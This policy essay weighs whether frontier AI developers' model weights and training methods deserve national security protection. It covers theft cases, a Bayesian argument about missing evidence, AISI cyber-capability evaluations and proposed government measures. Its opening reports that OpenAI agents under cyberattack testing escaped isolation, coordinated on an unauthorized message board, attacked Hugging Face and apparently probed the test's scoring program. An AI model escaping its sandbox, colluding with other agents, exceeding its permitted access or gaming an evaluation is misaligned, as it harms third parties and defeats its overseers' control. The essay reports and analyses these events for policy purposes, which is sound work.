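The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, the company found on 20 July that the attack had probably come from its own agents, which it had been testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. In an independent investigation published the same month, METR counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

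The victim announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own systems were behind it. OpenAI found this out a week after the attack ended. That is much shorter than Google's 19 months, but a program can do a great deal in a week, and in this case a second company had been looking for the intruder.

OpenAI was testing how dangerous the agents were, and the weak point was the test environment. An outside assessor might have found the problem beforehand by placing a harmless program inside the environment and checking whether it could reach another agent or an outside network. This test costs less than evaluating the model, and it needs repeating whenever the developer changes the environment or gives the agents new tools.

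### How far the missing evidence counts

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a state. Ding took designs, the 2023 hacker took conversations, and distillation doesn't involve taking the weights. Anonymous insiders have claimed that thieves regularly take weights, but nobody has publicly tested those claims.

Suppose that no government or developer has ever confirmed such a theft. How reassuring that is depends on how likely a theft would be to come to light. Let $p$ be the probability that someone would have given, before considering the silence, to a state having stolen frontier weights. Let $d$ be the chance that such a theft would by now be public and confirmed. If there are no false confirmations, the probability after taking the silence into account is

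$$P(\text{theft} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

An observer might start by thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a state has stolen from an AI developer. If nine in ten such thefts would become public, the lack of any public report should lower that estimate to about 9 percent. But a theft becomes public only if the victim notices it, somebody traces it to a state, and somebody with the facts discloses them. If each step has an even chance, the probability $d$ that a theft becomes public is one in eight, and the estimate should fall only to about 47 percent.

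The silence is stronger evidence against the claim that theft is routine. With the same value of $d$, and if thefts surface independently of one another, the chance that none surfaces is 88 percent for one theft, 26 percent for ten and 7 percent for twenty. That assumption of independence is doubtful, though. If a state has found a method that no developer can detect, or if officials always keep such discoveries secret, twenty thefts could stay hidden almost as easily as one.

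Nobody knows the real value of $d$, but the known cases suggest that it isn't high. Google had evidence of Ding's uploads in its logs but found it only after hearing about a conference in Beijing. OpenAI's executives knew of the 2023 break-in and kept it inside the company until two people talked to a newspaper. Because these cases became public, they probably make detection and disclosure look more likely than they are. Ding pitched investors under his own name, which a professional intelligence service would presumably not let its agent do. Most of the state attacks known to RAND's experts are secret, which also suggests a low figure.

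Victims also have ordinary reasons to stay silent. A disclosure can frighten customers and investors and invite other attackers to try the same route. An intelligence agency that learns of a theft from a source inside a foreign government may want to protect the source. But victims can have reason to speak up when the culprit is a foreign rival, as Anthropic did about distillation, or when prosecutors have a defendant to charge. The public record therefore probably overrepresents caught employees and accused competitors relative to patient intruders whom nobody identified.

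The public record is least informative about recent months. In Ding's case, more than 21 months passed between the first upload and the indictment. At that pace, a theft that began in early 2025 would become public only in late 2026, and one involving a model released this year might not become public until 2028.

Some considerations favour the developers. Weights are so large that their theft may be more likely to be discovered than a theft of documents. The distillation campaigns are also weak evidence that Claude's weights have not been stolen. If Anthropic's account is right, three Chinese companies ran thousands of false accounts to learn from Claude's answers, which would be odd if they already had its weights. But a state that had stolen the weights might not share them with those companies, and the stolen weights might belong to an older model.

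## The argument that these are national security assets

When a foreign state steals a company's trade secrets, the company is the obvious victim, and the police and courts already handle such cases. To show that the theft of a frontier model would threaten the whole country, and that the government should help to prevent it, someone has to defend five claims:

1. Frontier models give a state a strategic advantage.
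2. Stealing the weights or the algorithmic secrets transfers much of that advantage.
3. Capable states will try to steal them and can succeed.
4. Companies left alone will protect them too little.
5. Governments can supply what the companies lack.

The argument requires all five claims to be true. If companies would protect their models well enough unaided, or if officials had nothing useful to offer, a government could worry about theft and still leave the matter to the companies. If each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true and the claims were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent. A government might reasonably act on those odds if the possible harm were large enough. But each claim is also a matter of degree, and a small strategic advantage would justify much less government action than a decisive one.

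### Two versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had warned its board about Chinese spying, set out the best-known version of this argument in June 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thought that companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does knowledge work at least as well as people, by about 2027, and that superintelligence, which would far surpass people, would follow and decide any military competition. He therefore argued that the secrets behind it deserved the same protection as the plans for the B-21 bomber. He also thought that protecting them would help safety, because a country one or two years ahead of its rivals could slow down to make superintelligence safe, while a country one or two months ahead would have to race through the most dangerous period.

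Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but too little is publicly known about thefts to show whether he was right. Within two months of the prediction, Kannegieter (2024) replied in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's forecast of imminent AGI depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

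In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give three reasons for treating AI as a security matter. A rival state could use it to dominate others economically and militarily, terrorists could use it to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and people could lose control of it. (Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, at the time.) They cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group with AI help could do far worse.

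The two versions of the argument disagree about whom security should stop. Aschenbrenner wants to keep out China's intelligence services. Hendrycks and colleagues consider security against a superpower implausible, and want companies to be able to stop insiders who would release the weights on principle, as well as well-funded terrorists. They worry less about a superpower stealing a dangerous model than about someone publishing it, because publication would let anyone use the model and could not be undone. They rely mainly on deterrence to restrain rival states, since each state would know that the others could sabotage an AI project that threatened them.

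### What a frontier model adds to a state's power

The best public evidence of strategic value concerns cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models short exercises, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It calculated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed 80 percent of the time on exercises that would take an expert 16 minutes.

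That length is growing faster than it used to, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*, published in May 2026. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then considerably exceeded both trends.

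AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed the attack on a second network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

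These networks are easier to attack than real ones because nobody defends them, the model starts with access to the first machine, and it isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. Only six of the short exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, so the estimates for the newest models are especially uncertain. AISI acknowledges that its results don't show how models would perform against defended systems. However, it also lowers the scores by capping the amount of text a model may process in each exercise and by using simple supporting software. OpenAI agents also broke into a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

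A state with thousands of trained hackers gains less from such a model than a small group does. The state mainly gains the ability to attempt many more attacks at once. Its targets can use the same models to find and repair their flaws, and AISI notes that defenders have already reported significant advances in doing so. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers still have the advantage against power grids and water systems, whose operators may leave known flaws unrepaired for years. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can resist attacks better.

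A model's value for cyberattack therefore depends on who gets it first and how quickly everyone else repairs their systems. An intelligence service with a few months' lead could collect flaws that nobody else knew about. That advantage would be real but temporary, and much smaller than the one Aschenbrenner claims for superintelligence. His claim is a forecast about systems that don't yet exist, and tests on practice networks can't settle it.

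### How much of the advantage a thief would gain

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a capable model for free. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from July 2026, measured how far these open-weight models trail the best closed ones at cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well on short exercises as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

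This is a serious objection to the claim that theft transfers a strategic advantage. If a free model will soon be as good as the stolen one, the thief's advantage lasts only until then, and it is shorter still if he steals the model some time after its release. But the measurement covers only cyber capability, and AISI cautions that it does not predict whether open models will match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The measurement also compares release dates, and developers have their models before release, so a thief inside the company could have a longer lead than the one measured.

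The lag may also be short partly because of copying. The other open model in AISI's comparison came from DeepSeek, one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude. If distillation helps open models keep up, the short lag is partly a result of weak protection, and using it as proof that protection is pointless would be circular. But if the copying happens through customer accounts, guarding the weights more closely wouldn't lengthen the lag.

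Distillation also makes theft less necessary. However, someone using distillation can learn only from models that the developer lets people use, and still has to train their own model. Someone who steals weights avoids both limits.

A thief who steals a model's weights also needs computing power to run them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them, but a single cyberattack may need only a few chips. According to AISI, a 100-million-token attempt on one of the simulated networks cost about $85 at the developer's list price with either Opus model, so a hundred attempts would cost about $8,500. Running stolen weights on one's own hardware would cost a different amount, but a criminal group could probably afford it.

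Other uses need far more hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate automated AI research by imagining 10,000 copies of a model, each working 100 times as fast as a person. A terrorist group with the weights couldn't run anything like that, but a state with large data centres might. Stolen weights could make almost any thief a better hacker, but only a thief who already had enough chips could gain large economic or military power from them.

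#### The value of secrets

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods behind them, and he worried more about the methods. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), Gladstone AI's second report, says that the current and former lab researchers interviewed for it shared this concern. They generally believed that some insights could each make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes.

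Harris and Harris illustrate the value of secret training methods with a model at the level of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. If training it with published methods cost $10 billion, including the data centre, a rival with stolen methods might do it for $1 billion. They say these numbers are hypothetical. Because they assume the tenfold gain, the example shows what such a secret would be worth but isn't evidence that one exists. The secret would matter most to a rival who could raise $1 billion but not $10 billion.

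Harris and Harris cite three conceptually simple techniques in DeepSeek-V3 that, by their account, made its training more than ten times as efficient. DeepSeek published them. This supports the view that a few ideas can be very valuable, but it also suggests that Chinese developers can find such ideas themselves, in which case stealing them would only save a rival time.

Aschenbrenner puts the value of these secrets higher. He estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year, close to the historical trend that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. He expected American companies to be years ahead, so their secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. For comparison, he guessed that US export controls on chips had raised Chinese companies' computing costs about threefold.

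Those multiples depend on the length of the lead. At a threefold improvement each year, ten times the computing power is about two years of progress and 100 times is about four. If the lead were only four to seven months, the secrets would be worth about 1.5 to 2 times the computing power. The comparison is rough because a lag in cyberattack skill isn't the same as a lag in training methods, and a rival with fewer chips might be keeping up by having better methods. Still, it is hard to believe both that American secrets are worth a hundredfold advantage in computing power and that Chinese companies are half a year behind.

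### Whether states will try, and whether they can succeed

States have broken into organizations with better security than AI companies have. Aschenbrenner's examples include getting into a nuclear weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection, and taking 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. These examples show what an intelligence service can do to a target it ranks highly, but not that any service ranks AI companies that highly. In 2024, Aschenbrenner suspected that China's leaders had not yet grasped the importance of AGI and were not making their most extreme efforts.

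Harris and Harris conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. They interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, and part of their evidence is the judgement of an unnamed former defence official with long experience of counterintelligence. The official may know of secret cases, but readers can't check the claim. A named source with documents, or an official finding about even one company, would be much stronger evidence.

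Harris and Harris also advise assuming that the Chinese government already has every algorithmic secret the American labs have, and has passed them to its own companies. This fits badly with the high value they place on secrets. If Chinese companies had all the methods and were still months behind, something else would be holding them back, most likely a shortage of chips. Stolen methods could explain how they stay so close despite the shortage, but so could good researchers of their own, and Harris and Harris offer no evidence that would distinguish the two.

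*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, objects that this way of talking about AI helps create the danger it describes. The essay is about securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to the state's survival to justify exceptional measures. If American writers and officials insist that a company's secrets will decide the next war, other governments have more reason to steal them. This is a good reason to avoid exaggeration, but it doesn't show that the threat is imaginary. The objection also had more practical force in 2024 than it does now that Washington has a Super Intelligence Force.

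Other critics accept the threat but doubt that anyone can stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Chinese nationals make up a tenth or more of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many of the other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing them all would send talent abroad. Moving the rest to an isolated site would alarm rival states and might provoke the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues hope to deter.

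Security can be worthwhile even if a determined superpower could still get through. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a LessWrong post, makes this point but concedes that state-proof defences would greatly slow research. RAND's estimates suggest that even a leading cyber power can mount only a handful of its most ambitious operations a year, so a company that can defeat ordinary operations forces such a power to use one of them. Those defences also keep out criminals and weaker states.

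Aschenbrenner believes that even secrets are defensible, because perhaps only dozens of people at each company need to know how a breakthrough works in detail. He compares AI developers to trading firms, which keep their advantage although an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. The comparison is less reassuring against a state, because a rival trading firm can offer an employee money but can't threaten his relatives. Harris and Harris report from their interviews with intelligence professionals that the Chinese government systematically makes such threats.

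### Why a company might spend too little

Suppose that Tarnwick, the invented developer from earlier sections, can buy a defence for $200 million that would cut the chance of someone stealing its newest model from 20 percent to 5 percent. The defence is worth buying if

$$(p_0 - p_1)\,L > C$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the chances of theft without and with the defence, $L$ is the loss from a theft and $C$ is the cost. The reduction in risk is 15 percentage points, so the expected benefit is 15 percent of the loss.

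If a theft would cost Tarnwick $1 billion in lost business, the $200 million defence is worth $150 million to the company, which would lose $50 million by buying it. If the theft would cost society $10 billion, because the thief would use the model to attack hospitals and banks, the same defence is worth $1.5 billion. The defence breaks even when the loss is about $1.33 billion, which is $200 million divided by 0.15. Tarnwick's managers could fully understand the danger and still turn the defence down, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

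This result could reverse if Tarnwick had only a short lead over open models. If the $10 billion is the harm a thief could do in the 24 months before anyone could download an equally good model, and that harm is spread evenly, each month accounts for about $417 million. If the thief takes the model two months after its release and an open model catches up two months later, the theft causes only two months of extra harm, or about $833 million, and the defence would not be worth its price even to society.

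| Loss counted | Size of loss | Expected benefit of the defence | Benefit minus the $200 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnwick's own | $1 billion | $150 million | –$50 million |
| Break-even | $1.33 billion | $200 million | $0 |
| Society's, with a lead of 24 months | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Society's, with a lead of two months | $833 million | $125 million | –$75 million |

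On these assumptions, the defence is worth its cost only if a stolen model would stay ahead of open models for at least 3.2 months. With a lag of four to seven months between release and an open equivalent, whether it met that threshold would depend largely on how soon after release it was stolen. Assuming that harm is spread evenly over time probably understates the danger of the first weeks, when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

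A defence can also protect several models in turn. If Tarnwick's $200 million defence protected three, with the same chances and losses each time, the company's own benefit would be $450 million, and it would buy the defence without prompting. The example shows how a sensible company could underinvest, but whether real companies do depends on their actual costs and losses.

Mitch and colleagues give reasons both to expect good security from the leading AI developers and to doubt it. The developers have money, expertise, and reputations and intellectual property to protect. But they are racing each other, and a company that expects its rivals to skimp on security has a reason to do the same. Former employees have said that security was lax because companies did not want to slow down. Governments have intervened before where outsiders would bear most of the harm. For example, the US government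 set security rules for chemical plants partly because more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of one.

The race also explains why a company might reject a security measure that it would accept if everyone else did. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. A measure that slows research by 10 percent could make one lab fall behind the others if it acted alone, but not if every American lab adopted it. He thinks the country would be better off doing research at 90 percent of full speed than doing it at full speed and having a rival immediately steal the results.

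Gladstone's interviews suggest two explanations for weak security, and they call for different remedies. Harris and Harris think most lab executives underestimate how effective state espionage is. A former OpenAI researcher told them that, at his old company, executives understood the risk but didn't care, because they would lose more by falling behind than by having bad security. He said this was a guess. A good intelligence briefing might be enough to change the behaviour of executives who underestimate the threat, but it would do little to change the behaviour of those who understand it and expect no consequences. For them, the government would need to offer rewards or impose penalties.

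The harm a theft would do to outsiders is the hardest figure to estimate. Mitch and colleagues note that the AI industry, unlike the nuclear and electricity industries, has little precedent to show how a company's security failure could seriously harm society. Two people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions if one puts the harm at $1 billion and the other at $100 billion.

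### What a government could add

Companies can hire good security engineers, but they lack some of the government's information and powers. Intelligence agencies know how foreign services choose and break into their targets, but Hendrycks and colleagues say the agencies seldom share this knowledge with private firms. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the NSA and CISA could test companies' defences by imitating foreign attackers, and that the government could help vet employees, as it already does for transport workers. Legislators can also criminalise leaking certain information, which gives employees a stronger reason to keep quiet than a confidentiality agreement does.

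Aschenbrenner goes further and claims that security against a top state attacker is possible only with government help. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that China could probably steal the weights despite an all-out private effort to protect them, if stealing them were its first priority. The expert also estimated that bringing the chance of theft below 10 percent would take something close to a government project. This is one person's informal estimate, but it is consistent with RAND's judgement that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5.

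The obvious objection is that governments get hacked too. The 22 million clearance files in Aschenbrenner's list were stolen from the US government, and he admits that its record isn't perfect. Several national security professionals told Harris and Harris that the process for granting Top Secret clearances is too slow and ignores useful information, some of it publicly available.

Officials can also fall behind the industry they oversee. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. The office that investigates breaches of medical records lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while the number of incidents rose sharply. If an agency treated AI security the same way, its rules would apply to obsolete systems within a year or two.

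A government can help Google with security even if Google is better at it, because the government knows about secret attacks that the company doesn't. This supports having the government share intelligence and lend testers much more strongly than it supports putting officials in charge.

### Which claims matter most

Three of the claims are fairly safe to accept in modest form: frontier models are useful to an intelligence service, capable states can break into companies, and governments know things about attackers that companies don't. The argument depends more on how much advantage a thief would gain and how much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Both depend on how long a stolen model would stay ahead of models anyone can download.

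A short lead is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because he expected American companies to be years ahead. They may have already lost that lead through leaks, as he feared, or they may never have had it. Either way, the cyber results suggest that there is less to protect today than he expected. His best remaining argument is about a model that could do AI research by itself. He argues that a country that stole one could use it to build better models, so a lead of a few months might grow instead of disappearing. That country would still need enough chips to run the research.

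The open models are a more direct problem for Hendrycks and colleagues. If a terrorist can download an equally dangerous model in five months, locking up the original delays him by only that long. They therefore also propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of models that match expert virologists. Without such a limit, their main reason for guarding a company's weights disappears as soon as another developer publishes an equally dangerous model.

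## What national security treatment would involve and what it would cost

Two members of Congress could agree that lab security is a national security matter and still want very different laws. One might want the NSA to warn a developer when a foreign service is trying to recruit its engineers, while the other might want the government to take over the developer's research and move it to a guarded site. Measures between these two tend to cost more as they get stricter. The evidence for the five claims in the previous section may justify a warning but fall far short of justifying a takeover.

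### Warnings and test attacks

Sharing intelligence is the mildest measure. An agency that learns which foreign service is targeting a developer, and how, tells the developer, though it can withhold this to protect a source. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they exchange data about cyber threats with the government, but the act expires unless Congress renews it.

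Arnold supports the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, the bill for an NSA security playbook, but says its success will depend on the FBI's Counterintelligence Division, which is responsible for stopping spies who target labs on American soil.

Mitch and colleagues would also give developers more access to the government's penetration testers. CISA already tests the networks of power companies and other infrastructure operators that request it. The main expense is the time of skilled testers, who are scarce. A test also produces a list of the developer's weaknesses, which a foreign intelligence service would want, so somebody must guard the list.

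Mitch and colleagues give voluntary cooperation a low rating for the security it achieves, because each company still decides what to do with the advice. If the developer that most needs a test expects an embarrassing result, it may also be the last to ask for one.

### Conditions in federal contracts

The government can also refuse to buy from a developer whose security is poor. Congress chose this approach for the military in December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence policy act, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems his department buys and to make contractors follow it. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War.)

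Contractors would have to protect a system's weights, source code, training data and details of the methods used to develop it. The section of the act therefore covers algorithmic secrets, which many company policies treat as secondary. Its strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems, which include the systems used to command troops. This seems comparable to the upper end of RAND's scale, though the act doesn't mention RAND.

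The section applies only to systems that the department acquires. A developer that kept its most capable model for its own research could guard that model as it liked, except for any code or methods the model shared with one the developer had sold. The section also lists insider threats from the department's workforce but not from the developer's staff. The list of topics is open-ended, so officials could add the developer's staff, but Congress did not require it.

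Congress told the Secretary to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development. As the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out, Congress set no deadline for the framework. It asked only for a progress update by 16 June 2026. The framework is supposed to extend the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's scheme for checking contractors' defences. CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and was finalized in autumn 2025, nearly six years later. At that pace, the AI framework would be ready in late 2031.

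CMMC may not be a stable basis for this treatment. In July 2026 the department suspended the program's second phase for a 60-day review, according to a headline in *Jacob Harrison*, Crowell & Moring's profile of one of its lawyers.

Contract conditions burden the industry less than a general law would, because companies can decline the contract. That also means officials can't make the conditions very strict without driving developers away. Crowell & Moring expect the defence rules to influence the wider market, since a company that secures a model for the Pentagon may find it easier to use the same system for everyone. This is plausible for data centres and access controls, but less so for restrictions that slow research, which a company would have good reason to confine to its military work.

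### Binding standards

A general law would cover developers whether or not they sold anything to the government. In the version Mitch and colleagues outline, a developer would register its model, assess itself and receive a risk tier. It would then submit a security plan to a new institute in the Commerce Department, which would inspect the company, audit it and try to break in. A company that failed would first have to produce a plan to fix its problems. If it didn't improve, the institute could impose rising penalties, publish the failure or suspend the company's operations.

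Mitch and colleagues compare this scheme with three milder ones:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that government enforces | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Low |

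The ratings are judgements based on interviews and on seven existing American schemes in fields such as nuclear power and health care. Nobody has tried the strictest option on an AI developer.

By October 2026 Congress had not passed a law of this kind. California's SB 53, from 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but sets no minimum level of security. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the hardware they run on. How strict that requirement is depends largely on who decides what is adequate.

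A binding standard helps when a company would accept a costly measure only if its rivals had to accept it too, but it doesn't bind foreign rivals. It can also be hard on small companies. RAND's minimum of two dozen security staff for SL3 would be 40 percent of the workforce at a 60-person start-up. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by regulating only companies with highly dangerous models. But a small company could build such a model too, and its theft would do as much harm as the theft of the same model from a large company.

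### Vetting the staff

These measures do little to stop a trusted employee who decides to steal. Arnold wants federal vetting and security clearances for people who work on high-risk models, followed by continuous security training. Gladstone AI has made its own vetting proposals. Federal agencies already vet people who handle classified information, including contractors' staff, but they have no general power to vet employees of private companies that don't handle it.

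Vetting can be slow. Anthropic waited 18 months for the Top Secret facility clearance that allows it to support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). AISI found that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, so they could catch up with a new closed model at least twice in that time. That clearance was for the company, and checks on individuals can be quicker, but a lab that had to wait even six months for each new researcher would lose many recruits to competitors abroad.

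A check at hiring also can't catch someone who becomes a threat after joining. Linwei Ding began uploading Google's files three years after it hired him, and repeated checks might have revealed his Chinese start-up.

Because spies are rare, most of the people flagged by even a good check will be innocent. Suppose that two of the 1,000 employees at Tarnwick, the invented developer from earlier sections, work for a foreign service. A check that catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would flag, on average, 1.6 spies and about 50 loyal employees. About 3 percent of those flagged would be spies.

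Using nationality as a shortcut would be worse. If 100 of Tarnwick's employees were Chinese nationals and the company dismissed them all, it would lose 98 loyal researchers even if both spies were among them. If the foreign service had instead recruited an American with gambling debts, the company would lose 100 loyal researchers and keep the spy. Some of the dismissed researchers would presumably go to the rival that the policy was meant to keep out.

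American employers generally may not discriminate by national origin, but the Civil Rights Act makes an exception for jobs subject to a federal security programme. A clearance requirement would therefore let a lab exclude some people it couldn't lawfully exclude on its own. Critics can point to the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that the Justice Department began in 2018 and ended in 2022 after complaints that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent.

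Supporters of vetting can reply that Tarnwick could check only the people who can access the weights, judge them on conduct such as hidden payments from abroad, and let them appeal. If 100 people had such access, the same 5 percent error rate would put about five loyal employees under suspicion instead of 50, and the company could move them to other work while it investigated. This approach works well for weights, which few people need to access, but less well for algorithmic secrets, because the researchers who most need to know a new training method are often the ones who invented it.

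### Export controls and classification

The state can also make it illegal to pass on weights or research. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence for sending sensitive technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration applied this power to the unpublished weights of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. In May, days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

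Export controls can stop a developer from moving its weights to a data centre in a hostile country. They do little to stop thieves, who would ignore the licensing rules, though they give prosecutors another charge to bring. They can also apply within the company, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export. A broad rule on training methods might therefore require a lab to get licences for many of its own researchers.

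Classification is stricter. Arnold would treat high-risk models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. That would take a new law, because the executive order that governs most classified information covers only what the government owns, produces or controls, and a lab's own weights usually don't qualify. The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent, since under it a nuclear weapon design can be secret even if a private citizen worked it out alone.

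The Atomic Energy Act is not a very encouraging precedent for keeping AI methods secret. In 1979 the government used it to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. AI methods would be even harder to keep secret, because thousands of people around the world are working on the same problems. An American secrecy law would not bind researchers in China who found the same method six months later.

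National security treatment could greatly hinder outside research. University researchers and independent evaluators would need clearances to study the most dangerous models, and they might not be free to publish what they found. METR was able to publish its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI's agents had been a state secret, cleared officials would still have learned of the attack, but other labs might not have learned how the agents got out, and Hugging Face might never have found out who had attacked it.

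Arnold, who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, takes this objection seriously. He would divide models by risk. Developers of low-risk models would have to disclose very little. Developers of medium-risk models would face mandatory safety tests and have to be open about most things, but legal secrecy would cover their weights and new methods. Only developers of the highest-risk models would come under military-style rules. He would base the thresholds on abilities such as strategic planning and acting without supervision, and on whether a model keeps its goals when someone tries to change them.

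That arrangement limits how many people secrecy would affect, but it puts the most secrecy around the models that outsiders have the most reason to examine. A narrower rule might classify the weights and the training recipe while requiring the developer to publish its test results and disclose any serious incident. A safety researcher can learn a good deal about a model's behaviour without being able to copy it. The government already keeps secret the level of cyber capability that makes a model "covered" under Executive Order 14409, so a developer's critics can't check what that level is.

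### A state project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret under army control, but the Commission proposed a looser arrangement. It asked Congress to give the executive branch long-term contracting powers and money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which could remain private and do most of the work.

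A government that wanted more control might not have to buy the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept national defence contracts. The act also lets him control the distribution of essential materials. If he reserved enough computing power for a federal project, nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether he could do this without Congress or the courts is disputed.

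The security advantage is that the government could put the most dangerous work in a few places and apply its own rules on clearances, buildings and networks. The financial cost would be high but bearable. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of the American economy. In an economy of about $30 trillion, the same share is $120 billion.

The greater worry is power. With several competing labs, a chief executive who wanted to misuse a model would still have rivals with models nearly as good. A single project would put the best AI in the hands of whoever ran it, under secrecy rules that made it hard for journalists, judges or most of Congress to see what they were doing. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say whether a project would be a good idea. She interviewed experts about how to make one safer and proposes seven features:

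- Technical staff would have to report dangerous capabilities, and could use a formal process to resolve their disagreements with management.
- The project would have to stop at agreed danger levels, and staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause.
- A board of technical experts would have legal authority from Congress to block the training of a new model.
- Internal auditors, and a separate team that estimated the chance of catastrophe, would check the managers.
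- A geopolitical unit would follow rival projects and plan for crises, including stolen weights and an attempt by insiders to seize power.
- Engineers would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI.
- The board would set limits on how far AI systems could take over the project's own research.

As a model for emergency reports, she cites an American intelligence system from 1959 that within a year cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. For routine reports, she suggests requiring one each time the project's effective computing power (the raw amount, adjusted for better methods) grows by a set multiple. Over a hundredfold increase, a report at every doubling would mean six reports, while a report at every sixfold increase would mean only two.

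The board is the most important check on the abuse of power, but it is also the hardest to rely on, because the president would control the budget, the guards and the board members' clearances. Its authority could therefore exist only formally. Defenders of a state project can fairly reply that nobody elected the heads of the labs either, and that Congress can investigate a federal programme more easily than a company. Their case is strongest if several members of Congress from each party have full access from the start.

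A project could also speed up the race it was meant to win, because a secret federal site with a mission to beat China would look much more threatening than five companies selling subscriptions. It could also provoke the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect from threatened rivals, which they think could go as far as strikes on data centres.

On the other hand, a single project would end the race among American companies, and one director can order a pause more easily than five competing chief executives can agree on one. Hastings-Woodhouse wants leaders to keep that option open and abandon the race if they find they can't make the technology safe. That would be hard, because a director who had spent $120 billion on beating a rival would have to tell the president to stop while the rival kept going.

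### The danger in the word "security"

Some critics object to the national security label itself, whatever measure comes with it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde supplied the theory behind this objection in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They call presenting an issue as a threat to survival a "securitizing move", which becomes securitization only when an audience accepts that the threat justifies breaking the normal rules of politics.

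The theory is about how people treat a danger, and they can securitize a real one as easily as an imaginary one. Buzan and his co-authors generally saw securitization as a failure of ordinary politics. Emergency measures cut short the debate in which someone might have pointed out that they were unnecessary or wouldn't work.

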